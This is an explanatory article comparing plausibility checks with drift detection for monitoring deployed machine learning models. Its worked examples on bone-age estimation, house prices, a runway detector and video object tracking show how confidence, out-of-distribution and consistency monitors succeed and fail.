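# Checking whether a deployed model's outputs are plausible, compared with drift detection

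## Why deployed models fail without warning

A machine learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to examples. For instance, a training program can use enough hand X-rays, each labelled with a bone age by a radiologist, to produce a function that estimates bone age from a new X-ray. A model is deployed, or in production, once people rely on its outputs in their daily work. Monitoring means checking whether those outputs are still good. A plausibility check tests whether a single output, or a short run of outputs, can be right given the input and whatever else the operator knows. Drift detection tests whether a batch of recent inputs, outputs or errors still resembles an older batch. Operators need such monitors because a model can be wrong for months while everything around it runs normally.

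### A well-formed answer, right or wrong

Ordinary software often reports an error when it fails. A compiler rejects code that passes a function the wrong type of input, and many other faults raise an exception when the program runs. Machine learning software tends to fail silently instead, as Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton pointed out in *Failing Loudly* (2018) before comparing ways to detect changed data. A bone-age model does arithmetic on an array of pixels, which always produces a number. Given an image of a foot, or of a hand with the contrast inverted, it still returns an age in months that looks like any other. A classifier usually rescales its class scores to sum to one, and it picks a class whatever the input.

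*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 imaging algorithms that the Mayo Clinic built and runs on patients' scans more than 10,000 times a week. When a computer runs out of memory, the IT staff get an automatic email. When someone changed the description attached to a type of MRI scan, one algorithm stopped receiving images, its weekly run count fell to zero, and the team noticed. But when an algorithm outlines the wrong part of the body, no alert goes out, because the code finished and produced output. The paper calls such failures "technical successes". Someone has to spot the error by looking at the image, and usually reports it by filing a ticket.

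Models that don't work with images also fail without warning. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners from banks, online shops and technology firms. One participant's team had written a filter that discarded a quarter of its data, and took a few months to notice. Another participant described configuration mistakes that the software accepted as valid changes but that led to the wrong action. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 sources, notes that a system may stay available and return technically valid responses while its predictions get worse.

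### The correct answer comes late or never

In production, the correct answers (the ground truth) are rarely available in time to catch failures by checking each output against them. Naveed and colleagues note that correct answers may arrive late, never arrive, exist for only some cases, or change because somebody acted on the model's output.

A bank that predicts defaults faces several of these difficulties at once. It waits months or years to learn who repaid, and it learns this only about the people it lent to. The most awkward difficulty is that acting on a prediction can change the outcome. Suppose a model marks a patient as likely to return to hospital, the staff intervene, and the patient stays well. The staff cannot tell from the record whether the model was wrong or the intervention worked. Some teams in the focus groups of Leest and colleagues get round this by keeping a control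 group, a portion of the traffic that the model scores but whose scores nobody acts on. Others cannot withhold the intervention because of regulation or the consequences of a missed case.

Automation can also remove a source of ground truth. While radiologists read every film, a hospital can audit the discrepancies between reports. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, an article on systems that sign off normal films alone, points out that such audits are no longer possible once radiologists stop reading those films, and suggests that they read a random selection of the films the AI called normal. This method is sound but slow, because if one such film in 500 has a serious finding, a sample of 100 has about an 82% chance of containing none. Much current monitoring in radiology is less systematic. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*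 lists informal user feedback, retrospective audits and adverse event reports, and adds that these methods often depend on ground-truth labels too.

Testing before release also cannot fully predict how a model will behave once deployed. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) observe that most such tests take place in controlled environments, which cannot account for the changing conditions of real use. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, says in a request for public comment that developers evaluate many AI devices with retrospective tests or static benchmarks, which were not designed to predict behaviour in a changing clinic.

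### What can drift

Rao and colleagues call the common terminology of monitoring nascent, and people use the same words for different things. Let x be an input, y the correct answer for it, f the model and f(x) the model's output. The distribution p(x) describes how often each sort of input occurs, and p(y|x) describes how often each answer is correct for a given input. Drift is any change over time in the distribution of inputs, outputs or correct answers. In *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a survey of monitoring research, Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) write three forms of drift as inequalities between old and new data.

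Take a model that estimates what homes will sell for, where x is the description of a home and y the price it fetches.

- Input drift: p_old(x) ≠ p_new(x). The estate agency opens a country office, and cottages start to arrive among the flats. If a cottage of a given description still sells for what it would have sold for before, p(y|x) has not moved, and the change is a covariate shift.
- Concept drift: p_old(y|x) ≠ p_new(y|x). Mortgage rates rise, and the same flat, with the same description, sells for a tenth less.
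- Prediction drift: p_old(f(x)) ≠ p_new(f(x)). The average estimate climbs from 300,000 to 360,000 within a month.
- Performance drift: the model's error rate, or some other measure of its quality, changes. Last year the estimate was off by more than a tenth in about 3 sales out of 100, and this year in 6.

These four events are related. If f is deterministic and unchanged, the distribution of its outputs can change only when the distribution of its inputs does, so prediction drift implies input drift. Input drift does not imply prediction drift, because very different inputs can produce the same distribution of estimates. Concept drift may change neither distribution. If mortgage rates rise while the mix of homes for sale stays the same, p(x) and p(f(x)) do not change, but the estimates become too high. A monitor that checks only inputs and outputs cannot detect this, however refined its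 statistics.

Input drift does damage when it shifts the inputs towards kinds on which the model makes more errors. The overall error rate is an average of the error rates on each kind of input, weighted by how often that kind occurs. Suppose the estimate is badly off for 2% of flats and 10% of cottages. If one home in ten is a cottage, the overall rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%. If half are cottages, it is 6%. A change of distribution that raises the model's error in this way is called a harmful shift, and it can happen even though neither the model nor the housing market has changed. If the mix had moved towards flats instead, the error rate would have fallen and the shift would have been benign.

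### One output now, or a batch against the past

A plausibility check needs an input, an output and some outside knowledge, such as a rule, a second measurement or a fact on file. Its result applies to that one output and can be available before anyone acts on it. A drift detector needs a current batch of data and a reference window, the past data used as the standard. It tests statistically whether both could have come from the same distribution. Rabanser and colleagues state that their method detects a shift in the data as a whole and cannot decide whether a given sample belongs to the old distribution.

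Plausibility checks and drift detection can overlap. One team in the focus groups of Leest and colleagues knows from its business that about 5% of cases should come out positive, and treats a jump to 20% as a clear sign that something is wrong with the population or the model. A drift detector would probably flag the same jump, but it compares the rate with past data, while the team compares it with what it knows about the world. If a model was wrong from its first day, it is also wrong in the reference window, so a drift detector has no change to detect. A check against outside knowledge could catch the error, provided that the knowledge is good.

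A drift alert also leaves open what to do, because different causes can produce the same statistic. The survey by Leest and colleagues gives the example of a model that predicts which customers of a website will leave. Page visits by younger users suddenly drop, and the detector fires. If a marketing campaign has drawn in older shoppers for a week, the engineer should wait. If a competitor's flash sale has changed how younger users behave, the model needs retraining. If a silent change in the data format has corrupted the input, the pipeline needs repair.

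### Counting alarms

Most monitors compute a number and raise an alert when it crosses a chosen threshold. To illustrate how the choice of threshold matters, suppose a model reads the totals off 1,000 invoices and gets 40 wrong, and a monitor raises 50 alerts.

| | Total is wrong | Total is right | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| No alert | 10 | 940 | 950 |
| All | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

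The 20 alerts on correct totals are false alarms. Precision is the share of alerts triggered by real failures, here 30 out of 50, or 60%. Recall is the share of real failures that trigger an alert, here 30 out of 40, or 75%. A more sensitive threshold might catch 38 of the 40 wrong totals but raise 82 false alarms, which would increase recall to 95% and reduce precision to 32%.

A monitor's precision also depends on the model's error rate. Suppose a better model misreads only 4 totals in 1,000, and the monitor performs as it did at the original threshold. The monitor catches 3 of the 4 errors and raises about 21 false alarms, so only one alert in eight is real. Staff will complain about the monitor, but its precision is lower only because the model makes fewer errors.

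Filling in such a table requires knowing which totals are wrong, and this ground truth is not available in production. In daily use the operator has only the right-hand column, which shows 50 alerts and 950 cases without one. Precision and recall figures therefore come from test data with known answers or from a sample checked by hand.

Drift detectors are evaluated by batch, and whether an alert is correct depends on what the detector is for. If a detector fires when cottages start appearing in the inputs, it has correctly detected a change in the input distribution, p(x). But if the owner wanted to know whether the model's estimates had got worse, and they have not, the same alert is a false alarm.

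### An invented example: bone age

Suppose a hospital uses a model to estimate bone age from 1,000 hand X-rays a day. Doctors order these X-rays to investigate short stature, early or late puberty and hormonal disorders. Let x be the X-ray, f(x) the model's estimate, and y the bone age that expert radiologists would assign by comparing the image with the reference plates in the Greulich and Pyle Atlas. Radiologists don't have time to determine y for every image.

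The patient's actual age, call it a, is on file, but the model does not receive it. The plausibility check flags any estimate more than 4 years from the actual age:

flag if |f(x) − a| > 4 years.

Withholding the patient's age from the model matters because the model could otherwise rely on it, and an estimate close to that age would then be weak evidence that the model had read the bones properly. Commercial software already contains similar checks. BoneXpert estimates an age from each of up to 21 bones in the hand. According to *Accuracy and self-validation of automated bone age determination*, it drops any bone whose estimate is more than 2.4 years from the average and rejects the image if fewer than 8 bones remain.

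With a 4-year margin, the check should rarely fire on children whose hand X-rays are normal. *Agreement between three state-of-the-art deep learning bone age estimation models* (Somasundaram, Ayyala and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 7,189 children aged 2 to 18 who had normal hand X-rays taken after an injury. On average, the models estimated the children's ages as 3 to 7 months above their actual ages. For the model with the smallest average gap, the middle 95% of differences ran from about 24 months below the actual age to 30 months above it. If the differences follow a bell curve, this 54.2-month range spans 3.92 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is 13.8 months, or 1.15 years. The other two models have almost the same standard deviation. A 4-year gap is therefore about three standard deviations from the average, and the check should fire on roughly one image in a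 thousand in children like these.

Children in a growth clinic differ somewhat from these, and their bone age can be far from their actual age. A girl of twelve with a hormonal disorder may really have the bones of a seven-year-old, and the check would then flag a correct estimate of seven. The relation between the two ages can also change over time in healthy children. The atlas is based on Ohio children whom researchers followed between 1931 and 1942, and Somasundaram and colleagues suspect that children today mature earlier. A shift of a few months hardly matters when the check allows a margin of 4 years.

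The margin also causes the check to miss some large errors. On 200 test images with expert labels, the three models were off by 4.6 to 6.2 months on average. If the hypothetical model estimated a bone age of thirteen from the hand image of a ten-year-old boy whose bone age is also ten, its error would be about six to eight times those averages. That is large enough to mislead a doctor about his growth, but the check would not flag it because it falls within the margin.

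## Plausible, correct, confident and familiar: four different properties

An output is correct if it matches the ground truth, and plausible if it could be right given what the operator knows. It is confident if the model's scores strongly favour it over the alternatives. An input is familiar if it resembles the model's training data. In production an engineer can measure plausibility, confidence and familiarity, but not correctness. None of the three is a reliable substitute for correctness, because each can be present when the output is wrong and absent when it is right.

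### What a plausibility check adds

A plausibility check is a function

m(x, f(x), k)

that returns 1 to flag an output and 0 to let it pass. Here x and f(x) are the input and the output, as before, and k is knowledge that the model did not use. For the bone-age check, k consists of the child's actual age, a, and the rule that bone age is rarely more than 4 years from it.

Why does the definition need k? Suppose there is none, and suppose f is fixed and deterministic, so that the same X-ray always gets the same estimate. Anyone who has the X-ray and the model can then compute f(x), and learns nothing about the true bone age by receiving both instead of the X-ray alone. Information theory writes I(A; B) for the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. In that notation,

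I(X, f(X); Y) = I(X; Y).

A check without k therefore depends only on the X-ray, as the model does. It can catch an error only by processing the same pixels differently. So a check can contribute only outside knowledge (a rule about growth), further data (the age on file) or a different way of judging the same input.

This argument holds up fairly well, but each step needs a qualification. Some models are not deterministic. A language model usually picks each word at random from a weighted list of candidates, so the same question can get two different answers. The random draw is unrelated to the truth, so the output still adds no information about y. But the input no longer determines which answer the user received, so a check has to read the output to find out.

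The equation also ignores skill and effort. A nurse who cannot interpret X-rays learns a lot from the model's estimate, because the model condenses thousands of labelled images that the nurse has never seen. A check can likewise be useful without any new data. The pixels of a foot X-ray contain everything needed to recognise a foot, but the bone-age model doesn't use that information. A small classifier that separates hands from other body parts would catch the mistake, because the classifier's designer supplied k, the fact that the model is only for hands.

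The child's actual age is a more awkward case, because y is by definition the age that experts would assign from the image. The X-ray therefore determines y almost completely, and the age on file would add almost nothing for a perfect reader of X-rays. The recorded age helps because the model is not a perfect reader, and because poor contrast or a badly placed hand does not affect a date of birth. So k has to mean knowledge that the model did not use, not only information that is missing from x.

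House prices are different because a check can use information about y that x doesn't contain. The description of a flat (x) doesn't include the current mortgage rate, which helps predict the flat's price (y). Researchers have proved that, for a related reason, nobody can estimate a model's accuracy from unlabelled data without making assumptions.

### A second model trained on the same data

Suppose the hospital trains another bone-age model, g, on the same X-rays with the same labels, and flags an image when the two estimates differ by more than 2 years. This check uses no new data and no rule about growth. If g were an exact copy of f, the two would never disagree, so the check is useful only if they have learned different features. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), a survey of monitors for systems that interpret sensor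 data, points out that two networks trained on the same dataset may learn different features.

Disagreement between the models does prove something. By the triangle inequality,

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ |f(x) − y| + |g(x) − y|,

so if the estimates are more than 2 years apart, at least one of them is more than a year from the truth. Agreement proves much less. If the radiologist who labelled the training images tended to add a year for tall boys, both models would probably learn to add it too, and they would agree.

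How much this matters depends on how often the errors coincide. Suppose f and a second classifier each mislabel 5% of images. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 0.25% of images, and comparing them exposes at least 95% of f's errors. If they make the same mistake on 3% of images, the comparison exposes only 40%. Ferreira and colleagues say that the members of an effective ensemble, a group of models that do the same task, should be good, independent and sufficiently numerous. Sharing training data tends to make them less independent.

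A second model is therefore a weak sort of k, like a second opinion from a doctor who learned from the same textbook. Comparing the two models' outputs could equally be called a measure of confidence. Model assertions, which are hand-written rules such as "a car should not vanish for one video frame and then return", are better described as plausibility checks because they add a fact about the world, in this case about cars.

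### Two bone-age cases

The gap that the bone-age check measures has two parts:

f(x) − a = [f(x) − y] + [y − a].

The check uses only f(x) − a, which is the sum of two terms: the model's error, f(x) − y, and how far the child's bones really are ahead of or behind the child's age, y − a.

For the girl of twelve whose hormonal disorder has left her with the bones of a seven-year-old, an estimate of seven has zero error. The check flags it only because her bones really are five years behind her age. The output is correct but, given only her age, implausible. A check built on a statistical margin tests whether an output is improbable, not whether it is impossible, as a negative bone age would be. Plausibility also depends on k in a way that correctness does not. If the hospital adds her diagnosis to k and widens the margin accordingly, the same estimate becomes plausible, although neither the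 X-ray nor her bones have changed.

Suppose a ten-year-old boy has a true bone age of nine, and the model estimates eleven. The estimate is wrong by 2 years, but it passes the check because it is only 1 year from his actual age. It would still pass if the hospital narrowed the margin to 2 years. On the figures from Somasundaram and colleagues, that margin would also flag about 9% of healthy children, or about 90 false alarms a day at 1,000 images a day.

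A different k would be more useful. If his bone age was eight on an X-ray a year earlier, an estimate of eleven implies three years of skeletal growth in one year, and a check on growth rate could flag it.

The most worrying errors pull an estimate towards the child's actual age. If the model had estimated eleven for the girl with the hormonal disorder, the check would have passed that estimate even though it was wrong by 4 years. Yet the check flags the correct estimate for her, and she is just the kind of patient for whom doctors order the test. A flagged image should therefore go to a radiologist, who may well confirm the estimate.

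### Confidence

The simplest confidence monitor uses the softmax function. A classifier computes one raw score for each class. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive numbers that sum to one. For three classes with scores of 4, 1 and 0, the results are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The monitor compares the largest number with a threshold, such as 0.9, and rejects the prediction if the number is lower. It accepts this prediction because 0.936 is above 0.9.

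Softmax does not guarantee that these numbers are true probabilities, even though they look like them. Doubling all three scores leaves the classes in the same order but raises the largest number to 0.997. Ferreira and colleagues call softmax merely a normalisation technique and say that it often yields overconfident predictions.

The problem is worst for inputs that belong to none of the classes. Ordinary training does not reward a network for lowering its confidence on novel inputs. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) trained a network on three kinds of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset and tested it on a fourth. With three classes, every possible softmax output lies on a triangle whose corners stand for complete certainty. Outputs for the familiar clothing clustered at the corners and edges, and those for the unfamiliar clothing tended to do the same. The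 researchers had to set the threshold at 0.9 or even 0.99 to reject the new items, and the method still performed poorly when the network had been trained on only a few classes.

An ensemble gives another measure of confidence. The engineer trains several models, runs each one on the input, and looks at the spread of their outputs. If five bone-age models return 118, 119, 120, 121 and 124 months, they agree to within half a year. A variant called Monte Carlo dropout requires training only one network. It runs that network repeatedly, switching off random parts each time, and measures how much the output varies. Both methods need several runs for each input, which may be too slow for a vehicle or a robot. If the five models learned from labels that were a year too high, they would agree just as closely, but their answers would be about a year too high.

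None of these methods uses outside knowledge. High confidence doesn't make an estimate of seven for the twelve-year-old girl more plausible, because her age on file is the same however confident the model is. Ferreira and colleagues similarly conclude from practice that an output monitor needs additional context to work well, because the output layer carries less detail than the network's internal layers.

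### Familiarity

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector looks for inputs unlike the training data. Many detectors do this by examining the activity inside a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron passes a number to the next layer. In many networks, a neuron outputs zero unless its incoming signal is positive, so we can describe it as off or on. Layers near the output tend to represent high-level features, and images of the same class tend to produce similar activity there.

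Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, turned this into a monitor as follows.

1. After training, run all the training images through the network again and keep those that it classifies correctly.
2. For each image, write down which neurons in a chosen layer are on and which are off, as a string of ones and zeros. Store the strings separately for each class.
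3. Choose a tolerance γ and add every string that differs from a stored one in at most γ places. The number of differing places is the Hamming distance. With γ = 1, for instance, the stored string 001 brings in 101, 011 and 000. The enlarged set is the "comfort zone" of the class.
4. In operation, let the network predict a class, and raise a warning if the new string lies outside that class's comfort zone.

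They tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a network that misread 1.19% of the validation images. With γ = 0 the monitor flagged 7.66% of images, and the network had misread 10.7% of those. With γ = 2 it flagged only 0.6%, of which 31.66% were misread. These figures imply that raising γ made a flagged image more likely to be a real error, but cut the share of all errors flagged (the recall) from about 69% to about 16%.

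Cheng and colleagues stress that a warning is always genuine in one sense, because the network has produced a pattern outside the stored set. But on MNIST, even with γ = 2, the network had read about two-thirds of the flagged digits correctly. On German traffic signs, where they built the monitor for stop signs only, raising γ from 0 to 3 cut the share of flagged images from 32.92% to 4.58% and raised the share of errors among them from about 10% to 55%.

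Recording only whether each neuron is on or off discards how strongly it responded. The overview *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) notes that the Hamming distance loses its physical meaning if a monitor records more than one bit per neuron. Henzinger and colleagues' monitor uses the values themselves. For each class, it collects a layer's outputs for the correctly classified training images, groups them into clusters, and draws the smallest box around each cluster. In operation, it accepts a prediction only if the new values fall inside one of the predicted class's boxes.

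Their small worked example has a layer with two neurons. The four training points of class A span 0.30 to 0.52 on the first neuron and 0.45 to 0.51 on the second, and these ranges form the class's box. The box for class B runs from 0 to 0.04 and from 0.27 to 0.39. If a new image gives the values 0.45 and 0.50 and the network predicts A, the monitor accepts the prediction. The monitor rejects an image with 0.20 and 0.42 whatever the prediction, because it lies in neither box. It accepts an image with 0.02 and 0.30 only if the network predicts B. The test requires only two comparisons per neuron, and in the experiments it took less than a millisecond per image.

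A box also contains points that no training image produced, and a novel input can land on one of them. Enlarging the boxes reduces false warnings but makes the monitor miss more novel inputs. The monitor accepts every example used to build it, so it cannot detect errors the network learned from bad labels.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that distance from the training data does not measure whether an input is OOD. In their view, methods based on uncertainty confuse inputs that are hard to classify with OOD inputs, and methods based on features confuse unusual internal features with being OOD. For example, a model trained on hand X-rays might be uncertain about a blurred X-ray of an ordinary hand, which is not OOD, and might produce much the same features for a foot, which is. They find that tuning cannot remove the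 resulting errors, and that larger models, more data and hybrid methods do not solve the problem.

### Out of distribution and out of model scope

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not be a perfect detector of errors. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, make this precise. Let Ω(x) be the correct answer for x. The scope of a model f is the set of inputs on which it is right:

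D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}.

The ideal monitor m*_f returns 0 if x is in D_f and 1 otherwise. An input outside D_f is out of model scope (OMS). The ideal OOD monitor instead returns 0 if x comes from the training distribution and 1 otherwise. It does not depend on f, so two models with the same training data have the same ideal OOD monitor even if they make different mistakes.

The two ideals differ in two situations. When a model generalises, meaning that it answers correctly on an input unlike its training data, the OOD monitor rejects the correct answer. The OOD monitor also accepts a wrong answer when the model fails on an input similar to its training data.

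It is also hard to say where the training distribution ends. Guérin and colleagues brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, step by step. The network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. It is unclear whether the first brightened set should count as OOD, since the network still classifies four in five of its images correctly. They mention a cleaner definition, under which a set of images is OOD if accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. But that definition applies to a batch, so it is closer to performance drift than to a test of one input.

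The experiments paired each of three ordinary image collections with nine kinds of unusual data: three sets with unknown classes, three sets of altered images (brightened, blurred or pixelated), and three sets of adversarial attacks, which are small deliberate changes that make a network fail. With two network architectures, this gave 54 scenarios. The researchers first simulated a perfect OOD detector, which was easy because they knew where each image came from, and measured its recall, the share of the network's errors it caught. The median recall was below 93% for unknown classes. It was lower still for altered images and attacks, where the detector also rejected many correct predictions.

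The figure for unknown classes looks better than it should because it depends on how common such images are in the test. Suppose a classifier mislabels 7% of ordinary images. In a test with 10,000 ordinary images and 10,000 from unknown classes, it makes 700 errors on the ordinary images and 10,000 unavoidable errors on the rest, so a perfect OOD detector catches 93% of all errors. In a deployment where 1% of images are from unknown classes, 10,000 images include 100 unavoidable errors and about 693 ordinary ones, so the same detector catches 13%.

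They then compared six real monitors, including softmax thresholds and boxes, and found that the ranking depended on what the monitor was meant to detect. The box monitor clearly had the highest recall for the network's errors, but not for OOD inputs, so someone choosing a monitor by its OOD scores could pick the wrong one. They also tried a simple change to the boxes, leaving out the training images that the network gets wrong. Average recall rose from 75% to 77%, while precision stayed at 68% to the nearest point.

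Most published monitors still target unusual inputs. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) tabulates 16 monitors and the events each one captures. Only three entries mention the network's mistakes, such as missed objects or incorrect classifications. The other 13 list unfamiliar inputs, attacks or corrupted data. The survey concludes that no single monitor covers all the risks. It finds that input monitors detect obvious anomalies more reliably than subtle ones, monitors of hidden layers often need a lot of computation, and the network's overconfidence makes output monitors less reliable.

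### Three monitors on a runway detector

A system's operational design domain (ODD) is a further boundary, set by the conditions under which the system is specified to work. A foot X-ray is outside the bone-age model's ODD. A hand in an unusual plaster cast might be inside the ODD but unlike any training image. An ordinary hand that the model misreads is inside the ODD and familiar, but out of model scope.

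In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built one monitor for each boundary and tested them on a network that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. They classify a monitor as OOD if it uses only the input data, and as OMS if it uses the network's layers or outputs. The boxes therefore count as an OMS monitor, although Henzinger and colleagues designed them to detect novelty.

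The ODD monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against a cone of normal approaches. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and must not roll by more than 10 degrees. This is a plausibility check on the situation, with k coming from the navigation sensors rather than the camera. The OOD monitor measures the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges in each image, and rejects the image if any of the four is at an extreme of its range in the training data. The OMS monitor draws boxes around the values that correct detections produce in the network's last layer before the output.

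They trained the network on synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or reported one that was not there. The first three columns of figures below are shares of all test images, and the last column is calculated from them by division.

| Monitor | Errors rejected | Errors passed | Correct results rejected | Errors among rejections |
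|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | n/a |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other, since together they remove about half of the errors. But the network fails on 20.2% of all images, so about 20% of randomly rejected images would be errors. The last column shows that the ODD and OOD monitors do barely better than that, and only the OMS monitor does clearly better. Together, the three monitors reject 40.8% of the images and remove errors amounting to 9.7% of all images. Rejecting the same number at random would have removed errors amounting to 8.2%.

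The ODD monitor is meant to keep the system within its specification. An aviation regulator may want it to reject a picture taken from outside the approach cone even if the network finds the runway. By that standard, some of the "correct results rejected" are not mistakes by the monitor.

A further test used the same images with five kinds of corruption at three strengths. Under medium random noise, the network failed on 60% of images. The OOD monitor rejected every image, while the OMS monitor caught failures on only 3.7% of all images. The OMS monitor may have caught so few because these boxes apply to the runways that the network detects, so there is nothing to compare when the network misses a runway altogether.

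The OOD monitor also performed poorly on some types of image corruption. Under medium frosted blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, the network failed on 38.6% of images, and the monitor caught only 6 percentage points of those failures. Under light fog, it rejected 40% of images, but the network's error rate was slightly lower on those images than on the full set. Dario and colleagues accept a high rejection rate for corrupted images, which they expect to be rare, but judge that the monitors reject too many good results overall for use in safety-critical systems.

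### Choosing a threshold for an unknown threat

Most of these monitors require a threshold, but researchers often avoid choosing one by reporting an average over all possible thresholds. This average can show that a good threshold exists, but an operator can't use it to find that threshold before a failure occurs.

Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, studied this with 24 combinations of dataset, network and monitor, and nine threats for each: unknown classes, altered images and attacks of the kinds that Guérin and colleagues had used. They chose each threshold on one set of images and tested it on another set, which contained ordinary images and a single threat. The images for choosing the threshold came in four mixtures:

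- ordinary images only;
- ordinary images and examples of the threat that the test would contain;
- ordinary images and examples of the eight other threats;
- ordinary images and examples of all nine threats.

A hospital engineer who tunes a monitor on last year's normal X-rays is using only ordinary images. If a scanner once produced images with inverted contrast, the engineer can add images like those to prepare for that known threat.

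The researchers also needed a way to score thresholds. They began with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, but in 116 of 864 experiments it led them to a threshold that rejected everything. Such a monitor can have a high F1 score when most predictions are wrong. If the network is wrong on 80% of the tuning images, rejecting all of them gives a precision of 0.8, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.89. The researchers tried two remedies, balancing the tuning set by repeating examples from the smaller group and using the geometric mean of recall and specificity, where specificity is the share of correct predictions that the monitor accepts. A monitor that rejects everything has a specificity of zero, so its geometric mean is also zero. With balanced data, F1 led to more cautious monitors, which missed fewer errors, and the geometric mean led to monitors that rejected fewer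 correct predictions.

The best thresholds came from ordinary images plus examples of the threat being tested. Adding the eight other threats made the results worse. When the engineers did not know the threat in advance, a varied collection of other threats did not help, and ordinary images alone with the geometric mean worked best. Based on one example they examined closely, Dang and colleagues suggest that unrelated threats spread the monitor's scores so widely, for both correct and incorrect predictions, that the best threshold for the mixture suits no particular threat.

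This casts doubt on many published results. Researchers who tune a monitor on half of a set of attacked images and test it on the other half assume that the operator will know the attack beforehand. Dang and colleagues found that an operator without this knowledge cannot expect comparable performance, and operators install monitors mainly to catch unforeseen failures.

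## Checking outputs against one another

Model outputs can contradict one another, and a program can detect this without looking inside the model or knowing the correct answers. For example, a detector may find a car in one frame of a video, miss it in the next and find it again in the one after. It may also draw three boxes, as if around three vehicles, over almost the same patch of road. A model that classifies heart recordings may report atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm), then a normal rhythm, then atrial fibrillation again within 30 seconds. One classifier may accept a phrase as the name of a city while another accepts it as the name of an animal.

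This check takes several outputs at once, so the function from the previous section becomes m(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ), k). The k is a general rule, such as that cars don't vanish for a fifth of a second, that two solid objects don't occupy the same space, or that a city is not an animal. The same idea applies to text when we compare several answers that a language model gives to the same question.

### Model assertions

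Programmers have long used assertions, statements in code such as "this list is never empty" that raise an alarm if they are false. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to machine learning in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*. A model assertion is any function that takes the recent inputs and outputs of one or more models and returns a severity score, which is zero if the function flags nothing. For example, a flicker assertion might return the number of objects that flicker in a frame. The scores need not be probabilities, because only their order matters.

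An engineer can write such a function from scratch, or supply three things from which a software library generates the check:

- An identifier function, which determines which outputs concern the same thing. In television news, this could be the name that a model gives to a face.
- An attributes function, which lists what should stay the same for one identifier, such as the person's gender and hair colour.
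- A time limit T, in seconds. By default, each identifier may make at most one transition (one appearance or one disappearance) within any window of T seconds.

For heart recordings, the identifier is the rhythm the model reports. T is 30 seconds because European guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal to diagnose atrial fibrillation. Street video has no identifier unless the camera can read number plates, so the software gives each new box a number and tries to keep that number on the same object from frame to frame.

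When an attribute is inconsistent, the library proposes the most common value among the outputs with that identifier. For a missing box, the engineer has to supply a rule, such as averaging the positions in the neighbouring frames. Kang and colleagues retrained models on these proposals without new human labels. On a street video, the detector's score rose from 34.4 to 49.9 on a standard scale from 0 to 100.

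### The flicker check on five frames

Suppose a traffic camera takes a frame every 0.2 seconds and T is 1 second. The software has given one vehicle the number 7.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time (seconds) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Object 7 detected | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Box centre (pixels from left) | 100 | 110 | none | 130 | 140 |
| Class | car | car | none | truck | car |

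Object 7 disappears between frames 2 and 3 and returns between frames 3 and 4. These two transitions occur within one second, and the rule allows only one, so the check fires. The library proposes a box in frame 3 at (110 + 130) / 2 = 120 pixels. The object's class is also inconsistent. Three of the four detections are "car", so the library proposes "car" for frame 4.

With small changes to the example, the check misses the error. If the detector misses the car in frames 3, 4 and 5, there is only one transition, and the check passes because the car may have driven away. If the detector misses the car in all five frames, there are no transitions, so the check passes again. It also passes if the software loses track of the car during the gap and numbers it 8 when it returns, since object 7 has then disappeared once and object 8 has appeared once. The check can also flag correct output, such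 as when a car passes behind a lamp post for one frame.

The frames also have to be close together in time. Kang and colleagues did not use the flicker check on NuScenes, a dataset of driving scenes, because its frame rate, two per second, was too low.

Correcting by majority can replace a right label with a wrong one. If object 7 is really a truck, the detector was right only in frame 4, and the correction makes that frame wrong too. *BMCTrack-d* (2026) describes a system that recognises pigs by marks on their backs and takes the majority label over the last n frames. The paper acknowledges that most of those labels have to be correct.

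Some systems instead use persistence as a filter and report a detection only after several frames confirm it. A single frame of cloud or steam can trigger a false fire alarm. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) credits this method as the main reason false alarms for fire fell from 52% to 4%. Steam that looks like smoke in every frame would presumably still cause a false alarm.

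### Fifty flagged cases for each check

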